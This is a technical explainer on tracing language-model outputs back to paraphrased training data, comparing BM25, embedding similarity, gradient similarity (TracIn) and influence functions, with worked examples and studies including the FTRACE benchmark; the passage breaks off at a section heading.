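# Tracing language-model outputs to paraphrased training data: the limits of embedding similarity and influence methods

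## What it means to trace an output to reworded training text

Training data attribution scores each example in a language model's training set by how much it contributed to a particular output. The query is the output, usually together with its prompt, and the scores rank the training texts with the supposed sources at the top. Researchers compute these scores from shared words, from distances between vectors that represent texts, or from the mathematics of training. With all of these methods, a paraphrased source is harder to identify than a verbatim copy.

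Suppose a model completes the prompt "Barack Obama was born in" with "Hawaii", and its training set contains four sentences that could have contributed to the answer.

| Training sentence | Relation to the query | Shared content words (of Barack, Obama, born, Hawaii) |
|---|---|---|
| Barack Obama was born in Hawaii. | verbatim | 4 |
| Barack Obama's place of birth is Hawaii. | light paraphrase | 3 |
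| Obama's mother gave birth to him in the Aloha State. | heavy paraphrase | 1 |
| Barack Obama was born in Honolulu. | inference needed | 3 |

A paraphrase keeps the meaning of a text and changes its wording. It is light if most of the content words survive and heavy if few do. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, offer a stricter test, in which a valid paraphrase preserves the truth conditions of the original, so each sentence is true exactly when the other is. The Aloha State sentence passes because that is Hawaii's nickname. The Honolulu sentence fails because a person born in Hawaii may come from another town, and because it supports the answer only for a reader who knows where Honolulu is. Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training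 Data*, use the same two places to distinguish literal statements of a fact from indirect evidence for it.

Lexical overlap, the share of words two texts have in common, does not match these grades. The Honolulu sentence shares three of the query's four content words but doesn't state the fact, while the Aloha State sentence states it and shares only one.

### Resemblance, support and cause

Someone who asks where a model's answer came from may want the training text that most resembles the answer, the text that entails it, or the text that caused the model to give it. People easily confuse these three, including in research papers.

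Resemblance is a relation between two pieces of text. Judging it requires no view about what is true and no access to the model.

An entailing passage supports the fact in the query by stating or logically implying it. Worledge and colleagues call the search for supporting passages corroborative attribution, and they list exact match, valid paraphrase and textual entailment as three standards it can use. Entailment doesn't depend on the model either. The same passages would support the same answer from a different model, and a supporting passage need not even have been in the training set.

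Worledge and colleagues use the term "contributive attribution" for tracing an output to the training sources that caused the model to produce it. They define it by comparing the model with one trained on the same data minus one source. The comparison can use the models' loss, a measure of prediction error, or the meaning of their outputs. In the paper's example, a model gives the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometres. If the model trained without some source answers "3,475,000 meters", the source made no difference to the meaning, because the new answer paraphrases the old one. If it answers "At least 3,000 kilometers", the source counts as a contributor. Paraphrase therefore matters in the output as well as in the training text.

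Whether a method has missed a paraphrase depends on which of these questions it is meant to answer. Suppose the verbatim Hawaii sentence occurs a thousand times in the training data, and the model would have answered just as confidently without the Aloha State sentence. A ranking that puts the Aloha State sentence near the bottom is then a bad search for entailing passages, but it may still be an accurate ranking by leave-one-out effect, the change in a model's output after retraining without one training example. A page listing musicians born in Hawaii might contribute to the answer without mentioning Obama, by strengthening the model's tendency to follow "born in" with "Hawaii". An engineer trying to explain the model may want to find that page, even though it would be a false hit for a fact-checker.

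Researchers do not always use separate terms for similarity and influence. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a model whose "training data attribution" is a similarity search over about 11 billion chunks of text. The paper calls this search a scalable proxy for influence rather than a causal account. *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior* (Anders, Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues, 2026) reserves "data-influence" for methods that try to estimate the effect of removing a document, and complains that researchers often treat influence and similarity as the same thing.

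What a trace needs to find depends on its use. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, name credit and compensation for rights holders as one purpose of attribution, and Anders and colleagues add copyright infringement, breaches of privacy and bias. If a rights holder's article reached the training set through someone's rewrite, a search for exact strings will miss it. Exact matching has the same problem with test contamination, the leak of benchmark questions into training data. A filter for exact matches lets a reworded question through, and the model's score may then overstate its ability. An engineer who wants to delete the data behind a false claim or toxic behavior also needs to find every version of it. Worledge and colleagues single out debugging and paying authors as uses that require all the sources, whereas a fact-checker can often stop at one good passage.

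### Methods that compare texts

Every method below assigns a number to a pair: a training text $z$ and a query $q$. The oldest approach counts words. BM25, a standard formula from search engines, adds up a contribution from each query word $t$ that the training text contains. Apart from a constant that leaves the ranking unchanged, the version in Akyürek and colleagues is

$$\text{BM25}(z,q)=\sum_{t\in q}\log\frac{N+1}{N_t}\cdot\frac{(k_1+1)\,f(z,t)}{k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{L(z)}{L_{\text{avg}}}\right)+f(z,t)}$$

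Here $N$ is the number of training texts, $N_t$ is the number that contain $t$, $f(z,t)$ is the number of times $t$ occurs in $z$, and $L(z)$ is the length of $z$. The settings $k_1$ and $b$ are adjustable. The logarithm gives rare words more weight. In a collection of a million texts, a name that occurs in 1,000 of them gets a weight of 6.9, and a common verb that occurs in 50,000 gets 3.0. The fraction rises with each repetition of a word but levels off, and it is smaller for texts longer than average. If a word is absent, $f(z,t)$ is zero and the word adds nothing, even if the text contains a synonym.

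Embedding similarity replaces words with vectors. A text-embedding model is a neural network that turns a text into a list of numbers, often about a thousand of them, and its developers train it so that related texts receive vectors pointing in similar directions. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors $u$ and $v$:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

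The dot product $u\cdot v$ multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. Dividing it by the two vectors' lengths gives the cosine, which depends only on their directions. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. "Hawaii" and "the Aloha State" can score high even though they share no words, provided the embedding model has learned to associate them. An off-the-shelf embedding model contains no information about the language model under study, so its ranking would be the same for any model that produced the same output.

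Nearest-neighbour probing takes its vectors from the language model itself. As a model processes a text, each of its layers produces intermediate vectors, called hidden states. Rajani, Krause and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining and Improving Model Behavior with k Nearest Neighbor Representations*, ran every training example through two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, which they had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They stored one last-layer hidden state per example, rescaled it to give $\tilde h_i$, and did the same for the test input to get $\tilde h_q$. The $k$ training examples at the smallest distance, the set $K$, then serve as the explanation, each with a weight:

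$$d_i=\lVert \tilde h_q-\tilde h_i\rVert^2,\qquad w_i=\frac{e^{-d_i/T}}{\sum_{j\in K}e^{-d_j/T}}$$

The setting $T$ controls how sharply the weight concentrates on the closest examples. With $T=1$ and two neighbours at distances 1 and 3, the closer one gets 88% of the weight. Other researchers use cosine similarity instead of this distance, and Akyürek and colleagues average the hidden states over all positions in the text, which makes the method hard to distinguish from ordinary embedding similarity.

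Training texts whose vectors are close to an output's may not have caused it, even though the vectors come from the model. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, 2026) compared the hidden states of a model's answers to mathematics problems with those of its training documents, and took the ten closest matches for each answer. The matches reflected the style of the answers better than their quality. Answers that opened with "Problem" moved closer to a group of training texts about reasoning, but only 6.3% of those answers were correct.

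### Methods that follow the training

The remaining methods start from how a model learns. A language model has a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters, often billions of them. Its loss on a text, $L$, measures how badly it predicts the text: for a single word it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that word. A probability of 0.5 means a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.9 a loss of 0.11. The gradient of the loss, written $\nabla L$, is a list with one entry per parameter, and each entry records how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. A training step moves the parameters $\theta$ a little way in the opposite direction:

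$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,\nabla L(z,\theta_t)$$

The step size $\eta$ is a small number. This step lowers the loss on $z$, the text in use at that moment, but it also changes the loss on every other text, including the query. For a small step the change is close to the gradient of the query's loss multiplied by the movement of the parameters, which gives

$$L(q,\theta_t)-L(q,\theta_{t+1})\approx\eta\,\nabla L(q,\theta_t)\cdot\nabla L(z,\theta_t)$$

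So if the two gradients point in similar directions, learning $z$ also teaches the model $q$. This is gradient similarity, and the best-known method built on it is TracIn, which Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, introduced. In its ideal form TracIn adds up the drop in the query's loss over every step that used $z$. These drops, summed over all training examples, equal the total fall in the query's loss between the start and the end of training, much as the entries in an account book add up to the change in the balance. Nobody wants to replay a whole training run for each query, so the practical version uses a handful of checkpoints, copies of the parameters saved along the way:

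$$\text{TracIn}(z,q)=\sum_{i}\eta_i\,\nabla L(z,\theta_{t_i})\cdot\nabla L(q,\theta_{t_i})$$

A positive score marks a proponent, a text whose training steps lowered the loss on the query, and a negative score marks an opponent. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that relying on selected checkpoints may reduce accuracy. Akyürek and colleagues also divide the dot product by the lengths of the gradients, which turns it into a cosine. They do this because a few training examples with very large gradients can otherwise dominate every ranking.

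Influence functions start from a different thought experiment: give one training example slightly more or less weight, let training settle again, and see where the parameters end up. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought the technique to modern machine learning from robust statistics. With the sign that Sindlinger and colleagues use, the score is

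$$\mathcal I(z,q)=\nabla L(q,\theta^*)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\theta^*)$$

where $\theta^*$ stands for the parameters at the end of training. Removing $z$ from a training set of $n$ examples should raise the loss on the query by roughly $\mathcal I/n$. A positive score therefore means, as *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) phrases it for a classifier, that the model's confidence in its prediction would drop without the example.

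The new quantity is $H$, the Hessian, which describes the curvature of the loss. It is a square table that records, for each pair of parameters, how fast the slope of the loss along one changes as the other moves. Influence functions use the Hessian of the average loss over the whole training set. Koh and Liang interpret its inverse as a measure of the "resistance" of the other training examples. A single example can move the parameters a long way where the average loss is nearly flat, but not where it curves steeply, because there the rest of the data holds them in place.

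A toy model with two parameters shows how the inverse Hessian can change the ranking. Let the query have the gradient (2, −1), training text A the gradient (2, 0) and training text B the gradient (0, −2). The dot product with the query is 4 for A and 2 for B, so gradient similarity ranks A first. Suppose the average loss has a curvature of 10 along the first parameter and 1 along the second. Multiplying by the inverse Hessian then divides the first entry of a gradient by 10 and leaves the second unchanged. A's score falls to 0.4 while B's stays at 2, so B ranks first.

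For a model with 8 billion parameters, the full Hessian would have 64 billion billion entries, so everyone who applies influence functions to language models approximates it. Sindlinger and colleagues compare three options: leaving the Hessian out, which reduces the method to gradient similarity; TrackStar, which estimates curvature from compressed gradients of the training texts and queries; and K-FAC, which approximates the curvature layer by layer from smaller matrices. They add that the formula assumes training has reached a true minimum of the loss, which rarely happens with language models.

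TracIn and influence functions define causal influence differently. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) explains that influence functions and related methods define influence by a change to the training set, whereas TracIn treats the training set as fixed and tracks how the parameters change during training. The difference matters for reworded duplicates. Garima and colleagues point out that when a training set contains copies or near copies of an example, deleting one of them probably has no effect, even though together they shaped the model. A leave-one-out effect of zero is therefore a poor guide to how much credit the author of one of five paraphrases should receive.

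### How studies score a ranking

Most studies borrow their measures from search engines. Mean reciprocal rank, or MRR, looks at the position of the first correct text for each query in the test set $Q$:

$$\text{MRR}=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\frac{1}{\text{rank}_q}$$

Take a collection of three documents, and suppose word matching ranks them as follows for the query "Barack Obama was born in Hawaii":

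1. Barack Obama was born in Honolulu.
2. Barack Obama was born to a Kenyan father and an American mother.
3. Obama's mother gave birth to him in the Aloha State.

If only statements of the fact itself count as correct, the first hit is at rank 3 and the query scores 1/3. If texts that support the fact by inference also count, the first hit is at rank 1 and the query scores 1. Adding a second query whose first hit is at rank 1 under either rule gives a mean reciprocal rank (MRR) of 0.67 under the narrow rule and 1 under the broader one. MRR therefore depends on the labels as much as on the method. Some papers report it on a scale from 0 to 1 and others from 0 to 100.

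Recall@10 has more than one definition. In ordinary search, it is the share of all correct texts that appear in the top ten results, so a query with 50 correct texts can never score above 0.2. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) instead reports the share of queries with at least one correct text in the top ten. Madsen and colleagues use the term for a test of their search index in which each query is a chunk from the index and the correct answer is that same chunk. Their score of 96.8% shows that the index can find an exact copy, but the test doesn't measure whether it can find a paraphrase.

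MRR and recall measure how well a method finds texts labelled as correct, and the usual labels mark texts that state a fact. To measure a text's causal effect, Chang and colleagues use a tail-patch score. They train the finished model for one extra step on a single retrieved text and record the change in the probability of the target answer. If the probability of "Hawaii" rises from 40% to 43%, the text scores 3 percentage points. The final score averages this change over the top ten texts for each query and then over all queries. It measures what a text adds to an already trained model, which may differ from what the model first learned from it.

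Retraining a model on changed data is the most direct test of whether particular training text caused an output. Koh and Liang removed single examples from the training data of a small classifier of handwritten digits, retrained it, and found that the actual change in loss closely matched the predicted one. No one can do this for each document in a pretraining corpus, so studies of larger models remove or alter many examples at once. Rajani and colleagues deleted the 10% of a 1,666-example training set that their method retrieved most often, and BERT's performance fell by 4.6%, compared with 1.2% after random deletions. Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout the later training data of a 7-billion-parameter model. This raised its accuracy on a mathematics benchmark from 2.4% to 37.2% when its answers had to begin with "Chicken".

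Sindlinger and colleagues train one model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus without any examples of a chosen fact or grammatical pattern. They keep the queries that only the first model gets right, then check whether influence scores identify the withheld examples. This test is about as close to ground truth as attribution gets for a pretrained language model, but it depends on a filter that catches every wording. If the filter misses the Aloha State sentence, the comparison model may still learn the fact from it.

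## How a paraphrase can drop out of a similarity or influence ranking

BM25 ranks heavy paraphrases low because it counts shared words. Embedding and gradient methods don't count shared words, but they can also rank a paraphrase low. The cause may be the text around the paraphrase, the exact words the model predicted, other training texts that state the same fact, or a shortcut the researchers took before computing any scores.

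### One vector for a whole passage

An embedding model normally gives a passage a single vector, however many subjects the passage covers. Suppose, as an illustration, that this vector is the average of 20 sentence vectors, each of length 1. One sentence paraphrases the query and has a cosine of 0.9 with it. The other 19 have nothing to do with the query, the paraphrase or one another, so their vectors are at right angles to all of these. The average then has a dot product of 0.9/20 with the query and a length of $1/\sqrt{20}$, which makes its cosine

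$$\frac{0.9/20}{1/\sqrt{20}}=\frac{0.9}{\sqrt{20}}\approx 0.20$$

Now take a passage that never states the fact but stays on its topic. Each of its 20 sentences has a cosine of 0.4 with the query, and the sentences have nothing else in common. Averaging keeps the part they share and shrinks the parts that differ:

$$\frac{0.4}{\sqrt{0.4^2+(1-0.4^2)/20}}\approx 0.89$$

So a long article about Obama's early life that never names his birthplace could easily outrank an almanac page that contains the Aloha State sentence. Splitting the page into chunks of five sentences raises the score to $0.9/\sqrt5\approx0.40$ for the chunk with the paraphrase. Splitting it into single sentences brings the paraphrase back to 0.9, but the index then holds up to 20 times as many vectors.

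Real embedding models have a similar weakness, although they do more than average sentences, since each token's vector depends on its neighbours. In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) compared the score of a sentence that held the answer to a question with the score of the same sentence followed by the rest of its article. They used 250 questions per test, drawn from a set of Wikipedia articles with labelled facts. The embedding models scored the bare sentence higher, which the paper attributes to a "pollution effect" of unrelated text on the vector. They also scored documents higher when the answer was near the start.

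The harshest test combined several of these weaknesses. For example, for the question of who published the game *Assassin's Creed Unity*, one document repeated the game's name and added a sentence about its mixed reviews. The other contained the answer, with the same four unrelated sentences before and after it. Eight retrieval models preferred the document with the answer in only 0.4% to 8% of cases. Fayyaz and colleagues designed the pairs to be as hard as possible, so these figures describe a worst case. Averaging can't be the whole explanation, because ColBERT, one of the eight models, stores many vectors per passage and still preferred the document with the answer in only 7.6% of cases.

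A single vector also has a limited capacity. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, asked how many dimensions $d$ the vectors need if, for every possible set of $k$ texts out of $n$, some query is to return exactly that set. They required each text in the set to beat every other text by a margin of at least $2\gamma$, and proved that

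$$d\ \ge\ \frac{\log\binom{n}{k}}{\log(1+1/\gamma)}$$

In the proof, each set has its own query vector, and any two of these vectors must be at least $2\gamma$ apart. A space of $d$ dimensions can hold only a limited number of vectors that far apart. With a margin of $\gamma = 0.2$ and 10 billion texts, sets of 100 texts require at least 809 dimensions, and sets of 1,000 require at least 7,137. The largest embeddings in research use have about 4,096.

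Attribution doesn't need every possible set of passages. Ten restatements of one fact resemble each other, and their vectors can be close together. The bound becomes more relevant when each passage states many facts and so belongs to many groups. Weller and colleagues built a test of this kind, called LIMIT, from short profiles of invented people and the things they like. Each query asks who likes one thing, and exactly two profiles are correct. With 50,000 profiles, embedding models struggled to get even 20% of the correct ones into the top 100, while BM25, which matches words, came close to a perfect score because the queries and profiles used the same wording. When the researchers replaced the items in a 46-profile version with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", BM25's score fell by more than 89%, while that of an embedding model from the Qwen3 family fell by 38.9%. Dimension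 alone doesn't explain the embedding models' failures on the 46-profile version, because freely chosen vectors can solve it in 12 dimensions.

### Vectors that follow the wording

Even a one-sentence text's vector can reflect its words more than its meaning. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, tested this with sets of three texts: an original, a paraphrase, and a distractor that reuses most of the original's words but changes its meaning. A model passes if the original and the paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the distractor. The hidden states of the language models Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 produced errors at every depth, most often around the middle layers. Averaging over all tokens generally worked better than taking the last token's vector. When outputs are explained by nearest neighbours, the choice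 of layer and the way tokens are combined therefore affect which neighbours are found and how much they are matched on words.

Dedicated embedding models did much better when the distractor named a different person or place. They struggled when only an attribute (such as a color) or a relation (such as who did what to whom) had changed. Fayyaz and colleagues found that retrieval models favor exact name matches, scoring a question that says "US" higher against a document that says "US" than against one that says "United States", even though both documents answer the question.

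Embeddings do represent meaning, but a large difference in wording can outweigh it. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026) shows this in an audit of AI agent systems that rely on cosine thresholds. People who write test sentences usually make an opposite by changing a word or two, and an agreement by rephrasing the whole sentence. In the paper's data, the opposites shared about 72% of their combined vocabulary with the original, and the agreements about 6%. On data of this kind, every opposite scored as more similar to the original than every agreement did in 13 of 18 combinations of system and task. When the researchers held the overlap constant, the effect disappeared or reversed. Overlap isn't constant in training corpora. For example, a sentence denying that Obama was born in Hawaii shares more words with the query than the Aloha State sentence does.

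When a paraphrase is ranked against a large corpus, a small loss of similarity can move it down many places. If rewording lowers a text's cosine similarity from 0.9 to 0.8, and one in 10,000 of the texts in a corpus of 10 million lies between those values, the text drops 1,000 places. Frank and Afli (2025), in *PTEB*, had a language model reword the sentences in nine English benchmarks of text similarity, heavily enough to replace or move most of the words. Across five embedding models, the correlation with human similarity ratings fell by only 3.9 points out of 100 on average, and by 10.5 on the worst-affected benchmark. But these benchmarks don't rank paraphrases against a large corpus, so they don't measure how many places a paraphrase would drop.

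### What two gradients have in common

Gradient methods can also favour shared words, and a short derivation shows where. Take one layer of the network, which multiplies an input vector $x_i$ at each token position $i$ by a table of parameters $W$ to give an output $s_i=Wx_i$. Let $\delta_i$ be the error vector at that position: how fast the loss would change with each entry of $s_i$. By the chain rule, position $i$ contributes $\delta_i x_i^\top$ to the gradient. This is a table whose entry in row $a$ and column $b$ is entry $a$ of the error times entry $b$ of the input. A text's gradient for the layer is the sum of these tables over its positions. To get the dot product of two texts' gradients, multiply the tables entry by entry and add everything up. The sums over rows and columns separate, which leaves

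$$\nabla_W L(z)\cdot\nabla_W L(q)=\sum_{i\in z}\sum_{j\in q}\,(x_i\cdot x_j)\,(\delta_i\cdot\delta_j)$$

*AlphaToken* (2026) proves the identity for a single pair of tokens. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) derives the sum over all pairs and uses it to compute gradient similarity during training without storing the gradients. Each pair has one token from the training text and one from the query. It contributes its input similarity times its error similarity, so it adds nothing to the sum if either is zero.

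The first layer is the table that gives every token in the vocabulary its initial vector. Its input is a list with a 1 in the token's own place and zeros everywhere else, so $x_i\cdot x_j$ is 1 for two identical tokens and 0 for any others. If the table is untied, meaning the model doesn't reuse it to predict the next token, the formula gives two texts with no token in common a score of exactly zero from this layer, whatever they mean. The score is still zero with K-FAC, the layer-by-layer approximation of the Hessian. K-FAC adds a correction to each of the two similarities, but for these inputs the correction only gives rare tokens more weight and common ones less, much as BM25 does.

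At the output layer, a paraphrase can drop out of the ranking because of the error vectors. *Sketching the Readout of Large Language Models for Scalable Data Attribution* (2026) gives the error vector as the predicted probabilities minus a list with a 1 for the word that follows and 0s elsewhere. Suppose a training text and a query have identical contexts, after which the model gives "doctor" a probability of 0.4, "physician" 0.4 and one other word 0.2. The query continues with "doctor".

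| Next word in the training text | Error vector (doctor, physician, other) | Product with the query's error |
|---|---|---|
| doctor | (−0.6, 0.4, 0.2) | +0.56 |
| physician | (0.4, −0.6, 0.2) | −0.44 |
| the other word | (0.4, 0.4, −0.8) | −0.24 |

The synonym "physician" scores lower than both the exact word "doctor" and the unrelated word. The model already gives "physician" a high probability, and the two words compete for probability, so a training step on "physician" makes "doctor" less likely in that context. The negative score is therefore correct for the exact query and wrong only for someone who wanted to know where the meaning came from.

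In a longer text, these values add up across many positions. If a text matches the query's next word three times and uses a synonym once, the toy values sum to 3 × 0.56 − 0.44 = 1.24. With one match and three synonyms, they sum to 0.56 − 3 × 0.44 = −0.76. If we ignore pairs from different positions, the light paraphrase would be a proponent at this layer and the heavy one an opponent.

### Why gradients can still carry meaning

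In the layers between the input table and the output layer, the inputs are hidden states, which can be similar for "doctor" and "physician". The errors can also be similar, because a text that mentions either word may go on to "hospital", and the model has to learn the same prediction in both cases. The sum over the whole network can therefore be positive for texts with few words in common.

Even the gradient of the token-vector table reflects some of this meaning. *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* (Yeh et al., 2022) applies TracIn to that table alone, so the score is a sum over the tokens that two texts share. A shared token's contribution still depends on its context, because its gradient passes back through all the higher layers. In one of the paper's examples, the word "not" contributed 0.34 when both texts used it to express dislike, and −0.05 when one text used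 it in the phrase "not only". Texts with no words in common usually still share the markers that many models place at the start and end of the input. In two such pairs of texts, these markers contributed 1.15 for the pair with similar meanings and −0.05 for the pair with different meanings.

Yeh and colleagues then tested whether this was enough to find influential examples for a model that classified comments as toxic or harmless. For each of 40 test comments, they kept only the 5,000 of 50,000 training comments with the least word overlap. Deleting the top proponents and retraining the model lowered its score for the correct class by 0.018 on average, compared with 0.006 for proponents chosen from the last layer's gradients. When they left the markers and other common tokens out of the calculation, the score rose by 0.003 instead, so the common tokens had supplied the signal.

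This result answers the objection that no shared words means no score, but only weakly. The fall was 0.018, compared with 0.100 in the same experiment without the restriction on overlap. The 0.018 fall also depended on freezing the token vectors during training. When the researchers let the vectors change, deleting the examples chosen by any of the methods did not change the predictions.

Researchers also disagree about whether the first layer is the best one to use. Yeh and colleagues chose it because, in later layers, large gradients from different examples tend to point in opposite directions and cancel, which they thought made the scores less informative. Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, found little or no correlation between cancellation and the usefulness of a layer's scores. In their tests with larger models, attention layers in the early and middle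 parts of the network usually worked best. However, those tests measured how well the methods found deliberately mislabelled examples, and on one of the four models, Llama-3.2 1B, none of the influence methods beat random deletion. The result is a reason to try the middle layers on paraphrases, where the derivation also suggests they should do better, but it isn't evidence that they do.

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Concept Influence* that the problem lies instead in the query, because scoring training data against one string biases the results towards texts with similar wording. The doctor example supports this. Averaging the errors of two queries, one ending in "doctor" and one in "physician", gives (−0.1, −0.1, 0.2). Both medical words now score +0.06 and the other word −0.24. Kowal and colleagues go further and replace the query's loss with the activation of a direction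 inside the model that represents a concept. Their experiments traced broad traits such as "evil" and sycophancy, for which such directions exist. For a single fact about Obama's birthplace, using several wordings of the query may be more practical.

### Ten texts that state the same fact

A paraphrase can also score near zero because it made almost no difference. Suppose that a model trained on $k$ restatements of a fact answers correctly with probability $1-0.5^k$. This formula is invented, but it is realistic in that each restatement adds less than the one before.

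| Change to the training data | Probability before | Probability after | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| remove the only restatement | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 |
| remove one of two | 0.750 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| remove one of ten | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.001 |
| remove all ten | 0.999 | 0 | 0.999 |

Each of the ten restatements has a leave-one-out effect of 0.001, and these effects add up to only about 1% of the ten texts' combined effect. A method that scores each restatement near zero has estimated its leave-one-out effect correctly. Influence functions give such low scores partly because of the inverse Hessian. Each restatement adds curvature in the direction that the others also push the parameters, which raises the "resistance" that Koh and Liang describe and lowers all the scores.

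An effect this small is hard to measure even by retraining. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) point out in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* that two training runs on the same data can produce different models, because the starting values and the order of the data are random. If the probability varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.005, a researcher would need about 200 models trained with the text and 200 without it to put an effect of 0.001 two standard errors from zero.

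The Shapley value, a definition of credit from game theory, averages a text's effect over all the groups of other texts it could join. In the example, each of the ten restatements gets a tenth of the total, or about 0.1, which is a hundred times its leave-one-out effect. Wang, Mittal and colleagues approximate the Shapley value step by step during a single training run. Their simplest version equals the ideal form of TracIn, and a more exact one adds a term that lowers a text's score when the same batch contains similar texts. TracIn scores also depend on the order of training. A restatement used early, when the model's loss on the fact is still high, can score far higher than one used late.

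### Saturation and long texts

Gradients shrink as a model learns. If the model in the doctor example now gives "doctor" a probability of 0.98 and each of the other two words 0.01, the error vector for "doctor" becomes (−0.02, 0.01, 0.01), and its dot product with itself falls from 0.56 to 0.0006. Akyürek and colleagues call this saturation and suspected that it hides the sources of real facts, which a model has often learned before the training under study begins.

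Saturation affects the ranking differently depending on whether it shrinks the gradient of the query or of a training text. A smaller query gradient multiplies every score by the same factor, so the order doesn't change, at least while the gradient's direction stays the same. But when the gradients of the texts that taught the fact shrink, those texts move down the ranking and may fall below an unrelated text that the model still predicts badly. Gradients from earlier checkpoints should help, because the model had not yet learned the fact.

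Long texts can outrank a paraphrase when influence is scored by the dot product of gradients. A text's gradient is usually a sum over its tokens, so its norm tends to grow with the length of the text. Suppose the query's gradient has norm 1. A short paraphrase with a gradient norm of 3 and a cosine of 0.5 scores 1.5, while a long, barely relevant page with a gradient norm of 50 and a cosine of 0.05 scores 2.5. Dividing each score by the gradient norms leaves only the cosine, which ranks the paraphrase first.

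Normalisation helps keep long, irrelevant pages from outranking short paraphrases, but it also penalises a paraphrase that sits inside a long page. Suppose a page has 20 sentences whose gradients have length 1 and are unrelated, and one of them has a cosine of 0.9 with the query. The page's plain dot product with the query is 0.9, because the other 19 sentences add nothing to it. Its cosine is 0.20, the same as for the averaged embedding. One would have to measure a real corpus to learn whether the benefit or the penalty is larger.

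### Candidate lists that leave the paraphrase out

Computing a gradient means running the model forwards and backwards on the text, which takes too much computation for billions of documents. A common shortcut is to list candidates with a faster method and compute gradients only for those. If the faster method is a word-weighting formula such as BM25 or TF-IDF, the list may not contain the paraphrase.

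Suppose 5,000 texts in a corpus contain both "Barack" and "Obama", and the list has room for 1,000. Other things being equal, BM25 fills the list before reaching a text that contains only "Obama", and the Aloha State sentence never gets a gradient score. If the list includes 60% of a fact's paraphrases, even a perfect influence method can't find more than 60% of them. The results can also mislead people into thinking that the gradients favoured shared words, because the top texts all share words with the query, as did every text on the list before it was scored.

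Akyürek and colleagues avoided this problem by constructing lists that always include the true sources and distractors. This is a fair way to compare scoring methods, since the right texts are always available to each method, but it doesn't measure how many sources a search of the whole corpus would recover. Researchers can check a lexical filter with little compute by scoring a random sample of the texts it rejected, or by planting known paraphrases in the corpus and counting how many reach the list.

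### Predictions that experiments can test

| Mechanism | Methods affected | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| One vector per passage | embedding similarity, nearest-neighbour probing | The same paraphrase falls as the unrelated text around it grows, and recovers in a sentence-by-sentence search |
| Vectors that follow wording | embedding similarity, nearest-neighbour probing | Texts that reuse the query's words but change the fact outrank heavy paraphrases |
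| Word-specific gradients | gradient similarity, influence functions | Heavy paraphrases fall further than light ones, most of all in scores from the input table and the output layer |
| Redundancy | influence functions, leave-one-out retraining | Individual scores shrink as restatements multiply, but removing all of them changes the output |
| Saturation | gradient similarity, influence functions | Sources of newly learned facts rank higher than sources of facts the model already had, and earlier checkpoints do better |
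| Large gradients | gradient similarity without normalisation | The same long or unusual texts appear at the top for unrelated queries |
| Lexical candidate lists | any method applied after the filter | Paraphrases missing from the list reappear when the method scores the whole corpus |

A paraphrase can rank low for several reasons. If a corpus contains a heavy paraphrase of a fact and ten verbatim copies of it, the paraphrase may score badly because of its wording or because the copies make it redundant. An experiment can separate these causes by using a fact that occurs only once in the training data and varying how that text expresses it. Invented facts make this much easier, because the researchers know every place where the model could have learned them.

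## Made-up facts with controlled wording: the FTRACE experiments

Akyürek and colleagues ran the first quantitative test of whether attribution methods can find the sources of a fact. The test was published in 2022 and used mT5-base, a model with 580 million parameters, so its scores are a poor guide to current methods. The design is still worth knowing because later benchmarks reuse the test's data or try to correct its faults.

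### Planting facts in a model

Nobody can say for certain where a pretrained model learned a fact. Akyürek and colleagues avoided this problem with what they call novel fact injection. They looked for facts the model could not state, then fine-tuned it (trained it further) on sentences that state them. If the model answered correctly afterwards, it had presumably learned the answer from those sentences.

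The first dataset, FTRACE-TREx, uses real facts. Its training sentences come from TREx, a collection of encyclopedia abstracts whose sentences are labelled with the facts they express. Each training example hides the subject or object of a fact, and the model learns to fill the gap. The queries are short template sentences, such as "Mishal Husain works for ___", where the answer is the BBC. One labelled source for this query, which shares only names with the query and its answer, reports that the BBC broadcast a series of *Star Spell* and that Husain took over as its word pronouncer.

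The main results cover only queries that the model answered incorrectly before fine-tuning and correctly afterwards. Even these facts were not entirely new to the model, because mT5's pretraining data included all of Wikipedia.

Computing gradients for all 1.56 million training examples would have taken too long, so each query had its own small pool of candidates:

- all the labelled sources
- the top 100 results from BM25
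- 100 random examples with the same answer as the query
- 100 other random examples

Adding more texts to a pool can push a source down the ranking but never up. The scores of the neural methods (TracIn and hidden-state similarity) are therefore upper bounds on their scores in a full search. If one of the 100 random examples outranks every source, the first hit is at rank 2 in the pool, but at the same rate, more than 15,000 texts would outrank it in the full training set. BM25's scores are exact, because the pool already contains its top 100 results from the whole set.

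### Real facts: word matching wins

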